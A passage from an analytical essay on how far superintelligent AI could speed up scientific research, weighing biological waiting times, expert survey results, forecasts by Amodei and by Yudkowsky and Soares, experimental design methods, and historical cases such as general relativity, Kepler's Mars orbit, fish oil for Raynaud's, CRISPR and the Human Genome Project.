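The tenfold result depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that biology fixes only 3 of the 12 physical months. If it fixed 9, as it might in a study of ageing mice, the same factors would give a total of 9.4 months and a speedup of 3.8. The factor of 100 matters much less, since cutting it to 20 would add only about a month.

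### What eight researchers thought of it

The team then sent a web questionnaire to biomedical researchers who had led or coordinated studies in leading journals. Eight replied, each describing one of their own projects. The projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the worked example, but the share of time spent on cognitive tasks was similar, at 73%. The respondents then judged whether the factors of 100 and 25 were plausible for each task, assuming everyone involved, including journals and ethics committees, had the advanced AI.

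| Task | Average months | Factor too high | Plausible | Factor too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing knowledge | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Forming hypotheses | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Designing experiments | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethics approval and permits | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Carrying out experiments | 20 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Analysing data | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Interpreting results | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Writing the manuscript | 7 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
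| Getting it published | 14 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

They were most sceptical about hypotheses, design and laboratory work, and least about paperwork. They disagreed widely about biological and physical time limits. Three of the eight rated these a crucial limit on acceleration, one called them minor and one insignificant. How much they matter presumably depends on the project. One respondent had needed blood samples from 200 people, and another had measured an effect three months after treatment. All eight thought the scientific community's capacity to absorb new tools would be at least a moderate limit.

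One respondent's comment matters more for thinkism than the ratings do. The respondent recalled spending 12 months of laboratory time trying to optimise the wrong thing, and was unsure whether an AI that was faster but no cleverer would have avoided the mistake. A cleverer AI might have saved the whole year. Dividing the length of each task by a constant leaves out such savings.

As the researchers say, eight people are too few for the percentages to mean much. The respondents had also seen a summary of the evidence for the two factors before judging them. Those who answered "too high" could have expected research to go 50 times faster or only twice as fast, which would have very different consequences. Classifying publishing as cognitive is also doubtful, because most of the time is spent waiting for other people. In one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, peer review took 17 weeks,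 although reviewers spent only about six hours on each round. If publishing still took its 14 months and everything else sped up by the full factors, the average project would go only about five times faster, even with no biological waiting. But scientists can use a result before a journal publishes it, so slow publishing delays the official record more than it delays discovery.

By design, the study also leaves out the possibilities that matter most to the debate, which are replacing experiments on living things with simulations and using AI to reduce the number of experiments. It estimates how fast research could go with current methods, so it cannot settle whether a superintelligence would use different ones.

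### Amodei's forecast

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei does allow for research to change. Economists ask how much more a business would produce if it added one worker and kept everything else fixed. Amodei asks the same question about adding intelligence, and calls the answer the marginal returns to intelligence. A laboratory waiting for mice to grow old may gain little from more thought, just as an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots.

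He lists five things that could limit progress once intelligence is plentiful. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals run at a fixed pace and many experiments have to be done in sequence. The second is a shortage of data, and his example, like Kelly's, is particle physics. The third is that some systems are too complex or chaotic for anybody to predict. The fourth is human constraints, such as laws, trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits. The fifth is the laws of physics, which set limits such as the minimum energy that a computation needs.

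Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, counted from the arrival of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. According to cpwalker in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, Amodei said in February 2026 that he was 90% confident such an AI would exist within ten years.

Amodei's forecast starts from a guess that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He believes enough talent could increase the rate of these discoveries tenfold or more. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Some were made years after they had become possible. He thinks most do not depend on one another, so many teams could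 pursue them at the same time.

These are reasonable grounds for expecting a large gain, but they don't show that it would be tenfold. People who make several discoveries may owe some of them to money and equipment that earlier success brought. Amdahl's law also implies that a field can go ten times faster only if waiting that nobody can shorten or overlap takes up no more than a tenth of the time the work takes now. Hebenstreit and colleagues assumed about 8%, just under this limit, but the share in the 100-week project is 20%, well above it. Amodei gives no estimate of this share.

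He doesn't forecast a hundredfold gain because a century of progress in one year would require too many things to work the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new instruments. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, which would also be at least 100 times faster, so his doubt is about the single year. He expects a fixed delay because researchers must repeat experiments some minimum number of times to learn "things that can't be deduced logically", though they could do an enormous amount of work in parallel. This comes close to Kelly's position on the need to wait, but he expects the wait to last a few years.

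Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around the other limits over time. An AI might develop tests in cell cultures that answer questions which now need live animals, build instruments to collect missing data, or help to reform the trial system. He allows about a year for testing a very effective drug. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* disputes that figure. He also expects AI to improve itself, but thinks this will matter less than people suppose because the outside limits will remain. This is the weakest step in his argument when applied to superintelligence, because the AI he describes is only somewhat cleverer than the best people. If finding ways around limits takes intelligence, a far cleverer AI should find more of them.

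The biology writer Niko McCarty replied in *Levers for Biological Progress* that experiments may have to get faster before computer models can replace them. McCarty points out that nobody can reliably predict whether a gene from the cress plant *Arabidopsis* will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it. A virtual cell, a computer model good enough to replace such trials, would need much better data on how real cells change from moment to moment. Collecting those data requires faster experiments, which the virtual cell is supposed to provide. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a step in nearly all of molecular biology, still takes up to a week.

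McCarty also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques on why laboratories are hard to automate. One of Rodriques's projects kept failing, and it took six months to discover that a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket into the cell cultures. A robot following instructions would not have noticed the oily film on the liquid. A superintelligence with good cameras might well have noticed it, which would have saved months even though the cells would have grown no faster.

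### Substitutes for slow experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares accept Amdahl's law. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, which is only 2.5 times faster because choosing the groceries still takes an hour. They argue that research is less constrained than shopping because thought can often replace or shorten an experiment. They name six ways it can do this, some much stronger than others.

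**Finding the answer in old data.** Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of AI that learns to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation. This works because engineers understand moving bodies well enough to simulate them. McCarty's plant gene shows that biologists can't yet do the same for a cell. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite general relativity. They say eight years passed before it was first tested on new data, during the eclipse of 1919, but that careful thinkers could already tell it was right. The gap was eight years only if one counts from 1911, when the theory was unfinished and Einstein predicted half the correct bending of starlight. He corrected the prediction by reasoning in 1915, before anyone had measured the bending, which supports their case.

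Biologists have repeatedly found faster tests that are just as reliable. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* describes how one-step methods of joining DNA replaced multi-step ones over about 15 years. McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles in 9.4 minutes. But it is difficult to know that a faster test is just as reliable. For a slow process such as ageing, someone has to compare the test's results with the actual outcome at least once, which takes as long as the outcome itself.

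Running many quick, unreliable tests in parallel can give a reliable answer if their errors are independent. If each test is right 70% of the time, the majority of 25 such tests will be right about 98% of the time. But if the tests all use mouse cells and the drug acts differently in people, they will tend to be wrong together, and running more of them won't help. Shared errors like this are common in medicine.

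Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could speed up experiments by ordering one bacterium that makes all the drugs the AI wants to try, or one that takes instructions by radio. Such a microbe would save time on handling and delivery. But somebody would first have to develop it, presumably by experiment. It would still have to grow, and its products might poison it or react with one another. The drugs would also take as long as before to affect a patient.

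An AI could skip testing by building something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. Engineers do this when an extra option is easy to add. A GPS test satellite launched in 1977 carried a clock with a relativity correction that engineers could switch on, but they also tested Einstein's prediction by running the clock for about 20 days without the correction. *If Anyone Builds It* describes this slightly differently, saying that GPS satellites carried two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not. In medicine, extra options usually carry risks. If each of ten treatments had a 5% chance of causing serious harm, a patient who took all ten would have a 40% chance of being harmed by at least one.

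The remaining way to speed up research is to run many tests at once and have a powerful mind work out what the results mean. We can calculate how much good experimental design can save here.

### Ten tests instead of 500

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds is active against a disease, and each test takes a week. A scientist who tests them one at a time in random order will need about 500 tests on average, which would take nearly ten years.

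In a better method, the scientist numbers the compounds from 1 to 1,000 and writes each number in binary, using ten digits that are each 0 or 1. The scientist then prepares ten mixtures, one for each digit position. Every compound with a 1 in the first position goes into the first mixture, every compound with a 1 in the second position goes into the second, and so on. The ten tests run at the same time, so the search takes a week. If the first, fourth, fifth, eighth and tenth mixtures show activity, the active compound's number is 1001100101, which is 613.

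No intelligence could tell 1,000 compounds apart with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because nine tests have only 512 possible patterns of results.

Thought does replace experiments here, but it reduces the number of tests more than the time needed. A laboratory that could run 1,000 tests at once would also finish in a week, and Anissimov's machine for testing 1,536 compounds already existed in 2013. Pooling saves time only where tests are too scarce or expensive to run all at once, as with mice or patients.

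The method is also vulnerable to errors. If each mixture has a 5% chance of giving the wrong result, all ten will be right only 60% of the time. A wrong pattern of results usually points to the wrong compound, with no sign of an error. Testing each mixture three times and taking the majority result raises the chance of getting all ten right to 93%, but requires 30 tests instead of ten.

Interactions between compounds are harder to deal with. Each mixture holds roughly 500 compounds, so the active one may be too dilute to detect, or the others may block it or kill the cells. Two inactive compounds may have an effect together. If there are two active compounds, say numbers 3 and 5, their patterns combine into the pattern for number 7. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a fast mind can untangle results quickly, but when two situations produce the same pattern, the scientist needs another test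 to tell them apart.

### Choosing each experiment well

Pooling works well for a search in which all the tests can be planned in advance. More often, researchers use the results of one experiment to choose the next. Choosing experiments well was the most promising item on Anissimov's list, but Amodei mentions it only in a footnote.

Researchers have measured how many experiments better choices save, though not in biology. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed automated laboratories in chemistry and materials science where an algorithm picks each experiment. In the median result, the algorithm reached a given goal with a sixth as many experiments as the method it was compared with. That method was most often random choice, which is easy to beat, and most of the comparisons replayed old data instead of running new experiments. The saving tended to be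 larger when there were more quantities to adjust, which is encouraging for biology, where there are a great many.

Running fewer experiments doesn't always take less time. Suppose 600 week-long experiments chosen at random would find the answer, and so would 100 if each were chosen using the results of the one before. A laboratory with enough equipment could run all 600 at once and finish in a week, while the 100 would have to run in sequence and take nearly two years. A sensible AI would choose experiments in batches, accepting some unnecessary experiments to reduce the number of rounds.

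Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that choosing better hypotheses speeds up research by only a limited amount, however hard the problem. In the paper's model, a researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random, with a chance *r* of hitting a useful one. Each test therefore succeeds with probability β + (1 − β)*r*. Luuk sets β at 0.1 for an ordinary researcher and 1 for a perfect one. If half of all hypotheses are useful, the perfect researcher is 1.8 times faster. If one in 100 is useful, the perfect researcher is 9.2 times faster, and the speedup never exceeds ten times.

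This limit follows from assuming that the ordinary researcher spots the best idea one time in ten. On a very hard problem, people might spot it one time in 1,000, and the limit would then be 1,000. Luuk's own simulations include far weaker searchers, and a highly intelligent searcher was up to 82 times faster than the weakest of them. The result about waiting is more robust. When tests took 100 times longer, even the perfect researcher needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

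### What stays scarce

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, assumes that AI has become better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work done on a computer, and asks what would then hold science back. DeBardeleben names four limits: choosing which questions to pursue, getting physical access to the world through experiments and instruments, validating what the evidence supports, and having institutions that can make decisions and take responsibility for the outcome.

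Mathematics mostly does not need physical access, because a computer can both search for a proof and check it. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October 2026 released 722 manuscripts it had produced. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how much they can reduce delays in checking results.

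In DeBardeleben's example of a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment, AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and simulations reduce them to 40. The laboratory chooses six to make, but the instrument schedule has room for only two. Proposing another 10,000 compositions would cost almost nothing, but the schedule would still have room for only two.

DeBardeleben considers the serious objection that selection and validation are largely reasoning, so capable AI should make them easy too, and answers that a limit remains wherever a task depends on something inference can't supply. For example, an AI can't consult a measurement nobody has made or give itself the authority to accept a risk on the public's behalf.

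This answer is sound, but accepting it means giving up part of the original claim. A superintelligence could do most of the selecting and judge what a given set of measurements supports. Measurements and authority would stay scarce, though money can relieve some of the shortage of measurements. With more instruments, the laboratory could test all six of its materials at once, but a test that required leaving each material in a reactor for two years would still take two years.

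## Discoveries that waited for an idea and discoveries that waited for a measurement

Past discoveries give some idea of when science was short of thought and when it was short of measurements. Sometimes the data were in print for years before anybody saw what they meant. At other times scientists had the right idea, or several candidates, but had to wait for an instrument. Most of the famous cases involve some of both.

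### What Einstein had to work with

People who think a great mind needs little data often cite general relativity. Einstein began looking for a new theory of gravity in 1907, when hardly any observation disagreed with Newton's. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, describes how few clues Einstein had, two of which mattered most.

One was the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. Inertial mass is how strongly an object resists a push, and gravitational mass is how strongly gravity pulls on it. Newton's theory gives no reason why they should be equal. Newton showed with pendulums that they were equal to within one part in 1,000, and by Einstein's time experimenters had improved this to one part in a billion. Einstein took the equality as a sign that gravity and acceleration are the same thing seen in two ways.

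The other clue was in Mercury's orbit. The point where Mercury comes nearest the Sun moves forward 43 arcseconds a century more than the pull of the other planets can explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Le Verrier reported this discrepancy in 1859, and the right explanation came 56 years later.

For part of that time, physicists lacked experimental results as well as an idea. Einstein built general relativity on special relativity, his 1905 theory, which drew on decades of experiments with light, electricity and magnetism. After 1905, only thought was missing, and that took ten years. Without Einstein it might have taken much longer. Pitts (2017), in *Progress and Gravity*, quotes a guess by the physicist Hans Ohanian that others would have found the theory about twenty years later, through quantum physics.

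Einstein also made mistakes. In 1911 he calculated that starlight passing the Sun's edge bends by 0.83 arcseconds (0.87 with better values for the constants), half the true figure. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft theory, the *Entwurf*. According to Zahavy, they had come very close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak.

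That June, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso worked out what the draft theory implied for Mercury. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes their surviving notes. Einstein's first answer was 1,821 arcseconds a century, and he wrote "independently checked" beside it. He had used a value for the Sun's mass that was ten times too large, and because the formula squares the mass, the answer was 100 times too large. Calculated correctly, the draft theory gave 18 arcseconds. Einstein said nothing about this result in public and kept the theory for two more years, which Janssen and Renn consider perfectly rational.

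In November 1915 he had the right equations. They give the extra advance of a planet's orbit, in each revolution, as

*6πGM* / [*c²a*(1 − *e²*)]

where *M* is the Sun's mass, *a* the planet's average distance and *e* a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this is about 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians. Mercury goes round 415 times in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. The formula contains no number that Einstein could have adjusted to get the answer he wanted.

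The two years from 1913 to 1915 are good evidence for the power of thought, because finding Grossmann's mistake required no new observation, and a more careful mathematician could have saved most of that time. Zahavy doubts that language models could invent Einstein's starting assumptions but thinks they could find such an error.

### Did the wait for the eclipse cost anything?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It* that the wait for the eclipse of 1919 "didn't block any real scientific progress", because Mercury's orbit had already confirmed Einstein's theory. Whether they are right depends on what else a careful physicist might have believed in 1915.

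The main rival was a 1913 theory by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, which described gravity with one quantity at each point in space, while Einstein's needed ten. Einstein granted in January 1914 that Nordström's theory was the more natural of the two, according to *The Einstein-Nordström Theory* (2012).

| Theory | Extra advance of Mercury (arcseconds a century) | Bending of light at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) |
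|---|---|---|
| Newton | 0 | 0 or 0.87 |
| Nordström, 1913 | −7 | 0 |
| Einstein's draft, 1913 | 18 | 0.87 |
| General relativity, 1915 | 43 | 1.75 |
| Measured | 45 ± 5 | 1.60 ± 0.31 and 1.98 ± 0.12 (1919) |

Newton's theory gives two values for light because it doesn't settle whether gravity acts on light. The figure of −7 follows from a formula in *Conformal transformations and Nordström's scalar theory of gravity* (2010), and means that Nordström's theory predicted a slight shift in Mercury's orbit in the wrong direction.

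Pitts argues that before anyone considered Mercury's orbit, it was more reasonable to prefer Nordström's theory, because it was simpler. Even after considering the orbit, a physicist could have kept the theory by supposing that unseen matter near the Sun was disturbing Mercury. If Nordström's theory started out ten times as probable as Einstein's, and there was one chance in 100 of unseen matter producing the right disturbance, Mercury's orbit would make Einstein's theory ten times as probable as Nordström's. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a physicist in 1915 could have been fairly confident in Einstein's theory without being certain. The bending of light later ruled out Nordström's theory altogether.

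General relativity also implies that light leaving the Sun should shift slightly towards the red. The Einstein Papers Project's *Introduction to Volume 9* reports that by early 1919, almost all specialists in the Sun's spectrum thought their measurements contradicted this. They were wrong, mainly because moving gas on the Sun's surface also shifts the light. But a careful thinker in 1919 had to weigh one success against this apparent failure.

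The historical record supports Yudkowsky and Soares on some points. Theorists who understood general relativity didn't wait for the eclipse before working with it. Karl Schwarzschild sent Einstein an exact solution of the equations within weeks, and Einstein published a model of the whole universe in 1917. Brush (2010), in *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution*, found that experts considered Mercury's orbit stronger evidence than the bending of light, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say that scientists gave the theory no credit for Mercury because the data were old. Astronomers had tried for decades to explain the orbit and failed, so they knew how hard it was to find a rival explanation. This corrects Yudkowsky and Soares's history but helps their argument, since it means that good scientists can learn from old data without waiting for new predictions.

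In Britain, however, the wait did matter. *Relativity and Eclipses* (Earman and Glymour, 1980) shows that British physicists knew about Mercury but were still not inclined to accept general relativity, or even to take much trouble to understand it. Before 1919, the only articles in British journals that applied or extended the theory were by the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter. War and prejudice against German science explain some of this, and a superintelligence would presumably not have shared the prejudice.

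The eclipse data were also less clear than popular accounts suggest. In July 1919 William Campbell of the Lick Observatory in California told a London meeting that American photographs from 1918 excluded Einstein's larger value. The British teams got one result close to the prediction and one rather above it, and set aside the photographs from a third telescope that had lost focus. Campbell's 1922 expedition obtained a much more convincing result of 1.72 ± 0.11.

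An earlier measurement might have been more useful. Rain prevented astronomers from measuring the bending in Brazil in 1912, and war and cloud prevented them in Russia in 1914. As Brush points out, a successful team in 1914 would have found twice the bending that Einstein then predicted. That would have counted heavily against both Nordström's theory and the draft theory, more than a year before Einstein gave up the draft. A measurement might well have sped up the thinking, then, during part of the eight-year wait that Yudkowsky and Soares count from 1911.

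From the mid-1920s to the mid-1950s, few physicists worked on general relativity. Will (2014), in *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light*, attributes this partly to poor measurements. Deflections measured at later eclipses ranged from three-quarters to one and a third times the prediction, and nobody truly measured the gravitational redshift until 1960. Historians dispute how much the poor data mattered. Schlattmann and Vogl (2026), in *Tracing individual knowledge trajectories in a changing field*, review other explanations for the field's later revival, including private and military funding, new mathematics, and conferences that brought scattered groups together. Researchers had formed one large network by 1960, before the discovery of quasars gave them something new to explain, so the field had lacked more than good measurements.

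Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a faster civilisation would have found quicker tests, such as looking for black holes or putting clocks on satellites. Both tests need a lot of hardware. The 1960 test supports them better, since it needed only a source of gamma rays and a tower at Harvard. But it also relied on an effect in crystals that Rudolf Mössbauer had found two years earlier while experimenting on something else.

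### Kepler's eight arcminutes and the Higgs boson

Yudkowsky and Soares admire Einstein for needing so little data compared with earlier astronomers such as Johannes Kepler, who needed a great deal. In 1596, Kepler published a theory that there were only six planets because there are only five regular solids, such as the cube, to fit between their spheres. The theory was entirely wrong, although it was ingenious and roughly matched the distances astronomers then accepted.

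In 1600 Kepler went to work for Tycho Brahe because he wanted more accurate observations. Earlier astronomers' measurements had often been off by ten arcminutes (a sixth of a degree), but Brahe had reduced the error to one or two without a telescope. When Kepler tried to fit a circular orbit to Mars, his best attempt disagreed with Brahe's observations by up to eight arcminutes. He trusted the observations and rejected the circle, and by 1605 he had found that the orbit is an ellipse.

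Kepler could not have known this from the older data. The orbit of Mars is only about 0.4% narrower than it is long, and the older data's errors of ten arcminutes would have hidden a discrepancy of eight. A cleverer astronomer might have thought of an ellipse, since the Greeks had studied them, but would have had no good reason to prefer it to a circle. Brahe could not have compiled his record much faster either, because the most useful observations come when the Earth passes directly between Mars and the Sun, which happens about every 26 months. Kepler had ten such observations from Brahe's records, covering 20 years.

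The Higgs boson took longer still. In 1964 Peter Higgs and several other physicists proposed a field that gives some elementary particles their mass, and Higgs pointed out that it implied a new particle. Experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced its discovery in 2012. The theory didn't determine the particle's mass, so physicists didn't know in advance how powerful an accelerator they would need. The Large Hadron Collider makes a Higgs boson only about once in several billion collisions.

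Some of those 48 years were due to politics. The United States began building a more powerful machine that might have been ready around the end of the 1990s, but cancelled it in 1993. Physicists also used the idea long before they confirmed it. It was part of a theory that predicted two other particles, the W and the Z, which CERN found in 1983 at about the expected masses.

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed an elegant theory that united three of the four known forces and implied that protons decay, very rarely. In the early 1980s, experimenters watched thousands of tonnes of water for these decays and did not see them at anything like the predicted rate. The theory had excellent physicists behind it, but only experiments could show whether it was right. Amodei, who like Kelly uses particle physics as his example of a field short of data, thinks superintelligence might do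 little for the field beyond getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

### A remedy found in the library

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, made perhaps the clearest discovery by reading alone. In 1986 he proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. *EpiphaNet* explains that a few papers had reported thick blood and stiff red cells in patients with Raynaud's. Other papers, which never mentioned Raynaud's, had reported that fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Swanson inferred the treatment by combining the two sets of papers, neither of which had proposed it.

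Kelly's claim that nobody could work out ageing by reading the literature assumes that the answer isn't there. Swanson showed that the literature can contain answers that none of its authors know. He later found others, including a link between magnesium and migraine.

The fish oil still had to be tested in patients. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial in which doctors gave 32 patients either olive oil or 12 capsules of fish oil a day. According to PeaceHealth's *Raynaud's Disease (Holistic)*, the fish oil eased the spasms in 5 of 11 people after 6 or 12 weeks. It worked for people who had Raynaud's on its own but not for those who had it because of another illness, a difference that Swanson's reasoning did not predict. The doctors also had their own medical grounds for expecting a benefit, so they may not have needed his reasoning.

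How impressive the discovery is depends on how many other links the literature suggests. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything connected to Raynaud's by the number of shared links, and fish oil came 1,025th. Testing every candidate down to fish oil one after another, at 12 weeks each, would take about 236 years. Testing them all at once, with 32 patients each, would require nearly 33,000 patients. A better method, described in *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, used only records from before 1986 and ranked fish oil as high as 45th, which would reduce the time for one-by-one testing to about ten years.

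That is a large saving from better analysis of the same papers, and a superintelligence could presumably do better still, since it would understand the physiology and not just count links. But the designers of the improved methods had an advantage over Swanson because they knew which answer they hoped to see near the top. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* notes that researchers in this field have almost always tested their methods by repeating Swanson's first findings.

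### What biologists didn't know about CRISPR

Amodei cites the gene-editing technique CRISPR as a discovery delayed by a lack of insight. Biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If that were right, a few cleverer biologists might have developed gene editing by 1990.

In 1987, Yoshizumi Ishino's team was studying a gene in *E. coli* when they came across a short DNA sequence that repeated, with unrelated stretches in between. The repeats are part of an immune system, but the team didn't know what they were for, and *From Origin to the Present* says they attracted little interest. When biologists later found genes beside the repeats, they first thought the genes were part of a DNA repair system, according to *Novel CRISPR–Cas Systems*.

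The decisive clue was that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses that attack bacteria. Nobody could have noticed this in 1987, because hardly any of the matching DNA was in the databases. *CRISPR/Cas-Mediated Genome Engineering in Plants* attributes the long mystery to this lack of sequences. Scientists published the first complete bacterial genome only in 1995. Francisco Mojica, a Spanish microbiologist, found matches in 2003, and several journals rejected his paper before it appeared in 2005.

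*CRISPR-Cas gene editing technology and its application prospect in medicinal plants* describes a 2007 experiment in which researchers altered the CRISPR sequences of a yoghurt bacterium and changed which viruses it could resist. In 2008 Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that the system attacks DNA, and remarked that this could be very useful outside bacteria. Amodei dates this realisation to 25 years after the discovery of CRISPR, but it came within about a year of the first proof of what CRISPR does. Biologists then needed four more years of laboratory work to identify the molecules that do the cutting and simplify them into a convenient tool.

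Better thinking could have saved some of this time. The journals delayed Mojica by more than a year, and someone who had taken the odd repeats seriously might have deliberately sequenced more viruses or found a match in the databases a little sooner. But for most of the 25 years biologists lacked the necessary facts, so the case only weakly supports Amodei's claim that talent could speed up such discoveries tenfold.

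### Balloons, lenses and a wrong date

In *Think Twice*, Anissimov argues that the Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have built hot-air balloons, although nobody flew in one until 1783.

The hot-air balloon may be a pure case of a discovery that waited for an idea, because the Romans seem to have had the materials to build one. A cubic metre of air at 100°C is about 280 grams lighter than the same volume at 15°C, so a balloon needs about 1,070 cubic metres of hot air to lift 300 kilograms, which would cover one person, a basket and the fabric. That is a ball nearly 13 metres across, made from around 500 square metres of cloth. The Montgolfier brothers used cloth lined with paper, and a Roman sailmaker could have made something similar with linen. The Romans would have had to test small balloons first, as the Montgolfiers did, but those tests take minutes.

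His example of inoculation is much weaker. He says an 8th-century Indian text described smallpox inoculation, but he dates it to about 750 BC and asks why vaccination took another 2,550 years, until 1796. The text is from the 8th century AD, so the gap is about 1,050 years. Even that is doubtful, because historians question whether the text describes inoculation at all. The earliest firm written evidence comes from China in the 1500s, which leaves a gap of around 250 years.

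Edward Jenner introduced vaccination without using any knowledge of cells, which Anissimov suggests people may have needed first. Country people believed that anyone who had caught cowpox didn't get smallpox, and Jenner tested this by inoculating a boy with cowpox and then with smallpox. A thoughtful doctor could have done that earlier, wherever there was cowpox.

Anissimov begins the history of lenses with a piece of polished crystal, about 2,700 years old, from the Assyrian palace of Nimrud. It magnifies a little but may have been an ornament. Lenses spread around 1280, and Robert Hooke published his drawings of cells seen through a microscope in 1665, a gap of 385 years rather than the almost 500 that Anissimov gives. The telescope took about 320 years. Part of the problem was lens quality, since the lenses in early spectacles were accurate only near the middle. Covering the edges with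 a ring of card helps, and anybody who had thought of it could have tried it. An idea was probably missing here too, though better glass and polishing certainly helped.

### The Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project to show how clever people remove bottlenecks. The project began in 1990 with a plan to read all human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion, and finished two years early and $300 million under budget. They say better methods and equipment allowed most of the work to be done in the final two years. In fact, laboratories produced most of the sequence a little earlier, in the roughly 15 months before they announced a draft in June 2000, and spent the next three years filling gaps and correcting errors.

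At first, technicians sequencing DNA poured slabs of gel by hand and loaded samples into them. By 1998 they could buy machines that ran the samples through hair-thin tubes and reloaded themselves overnight. New software estimated how likely each letter of the sequence was to be wrong, so people didn't have to check them all. These advances helped cut the cost of a finished letter from several dollars to roughly ten cents.

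But researchers had already used thin tubes to read DNA in about 1990, and engineers took most of a decade to turn the method into a reliable product. More money also arrived in 1998, when Craig Venter founded Celera to beat the public project and equipped it with about 300 of the new machines. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, responded by doubling its support for the public project. Intelligence, money and machines all contributed, and no one can measure how much each one mattered. The same problem affects Anissimov's example of the Second World War, when he thinks innovation went three to four times faster than before. He puts military spending first among the causes. Some of the inventions he credits to those six years, such as radar and the jet aircraft, existed before the war began.

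Money could help so much because sequencing can be done in parallel. Laboratories can read thousands of pieces of DNA at once, so buying twice as many machines nearly doubles the output.

The project also left about 8% of the genome unread. The machines read several hundred letters at a time, and computers joined the pieces where they overlapped. Some regions repeat nearly the same sequence over stretches thousands of times longer than a single piece. Many arrangements of these regions would produce the same pieces, so researchers could not tell from the data which one was correct. They filled in nearly all of these regions in 2022, using machines that read tens of thousands of letters at a time.

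### What chosen cases can prove

Swanson's work on fish oil shows that published papers can yield a new, testable treatment. This one case refutes the claim that the literature never contains more than its authors put there. Kepler's work on Mars shows that good reasoning on poor data can leave a question open. Neither case shows how often such things happen, and participants in the debate choose the cases that suit them.

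Successful cases also look easier afterwards than they were. We now know that the odd repeats in *E. coli* mattered, but in 1987 they were one of many unexplained features of DNA, most of which have not led to anything comparable. Similarly, people remember Einstein's equations of 1915 much better than his draft of 1913, and Kepler's ellipses better than his nested solids. Someone who believed every brilliant and well-argued theory would have accepted all four. Pitts warns against "siding with genius as soon as possible", because Einstein made many mistakes and some of those that turned out well were lucky.

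There is also a bias in the other direction, because nobody can count the discoveries sitting unnoticed in today's data. Before 1986, no list of missed opportunities would have included the link between fish oil and Raynaud's. There may be thousands more like it, and if a superintelligence found them, past scientists would seem to have been very slow to notice them.

It is also harder to show that a discovery needed a new measurement than to show that thought was enough. If someone made the discovery by thought alone, then thought was enough, but a better thinker might have managed without a measurement that the actual discoverer used. To show that the measurement was necessary, one has to show that the older data fitted the rival answers equally well. This is possible for the shape of Mars's orbit, the mass of the Higgs boson and the repeated parts of the genome. It is much harder for CRISPR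 between 1995 and 2003, because the databases were filling up and may already have contained a match.

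## What large counts of discoveries show about pace

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. For example, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both worked out natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas concluded, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor.

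If they were right, this counts against thinkism. Someone would soon have each idea once its preconditions were in place, so few good ideas would probably be left for a cleverer mind to find, and science could go only as fast as its preconditions arrived. Kelly himself argued for inevitability in his 2009 essay *Progression of the Inevitable*. But some preconditions are themselves products of thought. Darwin and Wallace had both spent years collecting specimens abroad, which thinking could not have replaced. They had also both read Thomas Malthus's book on population, which is mostly argument.

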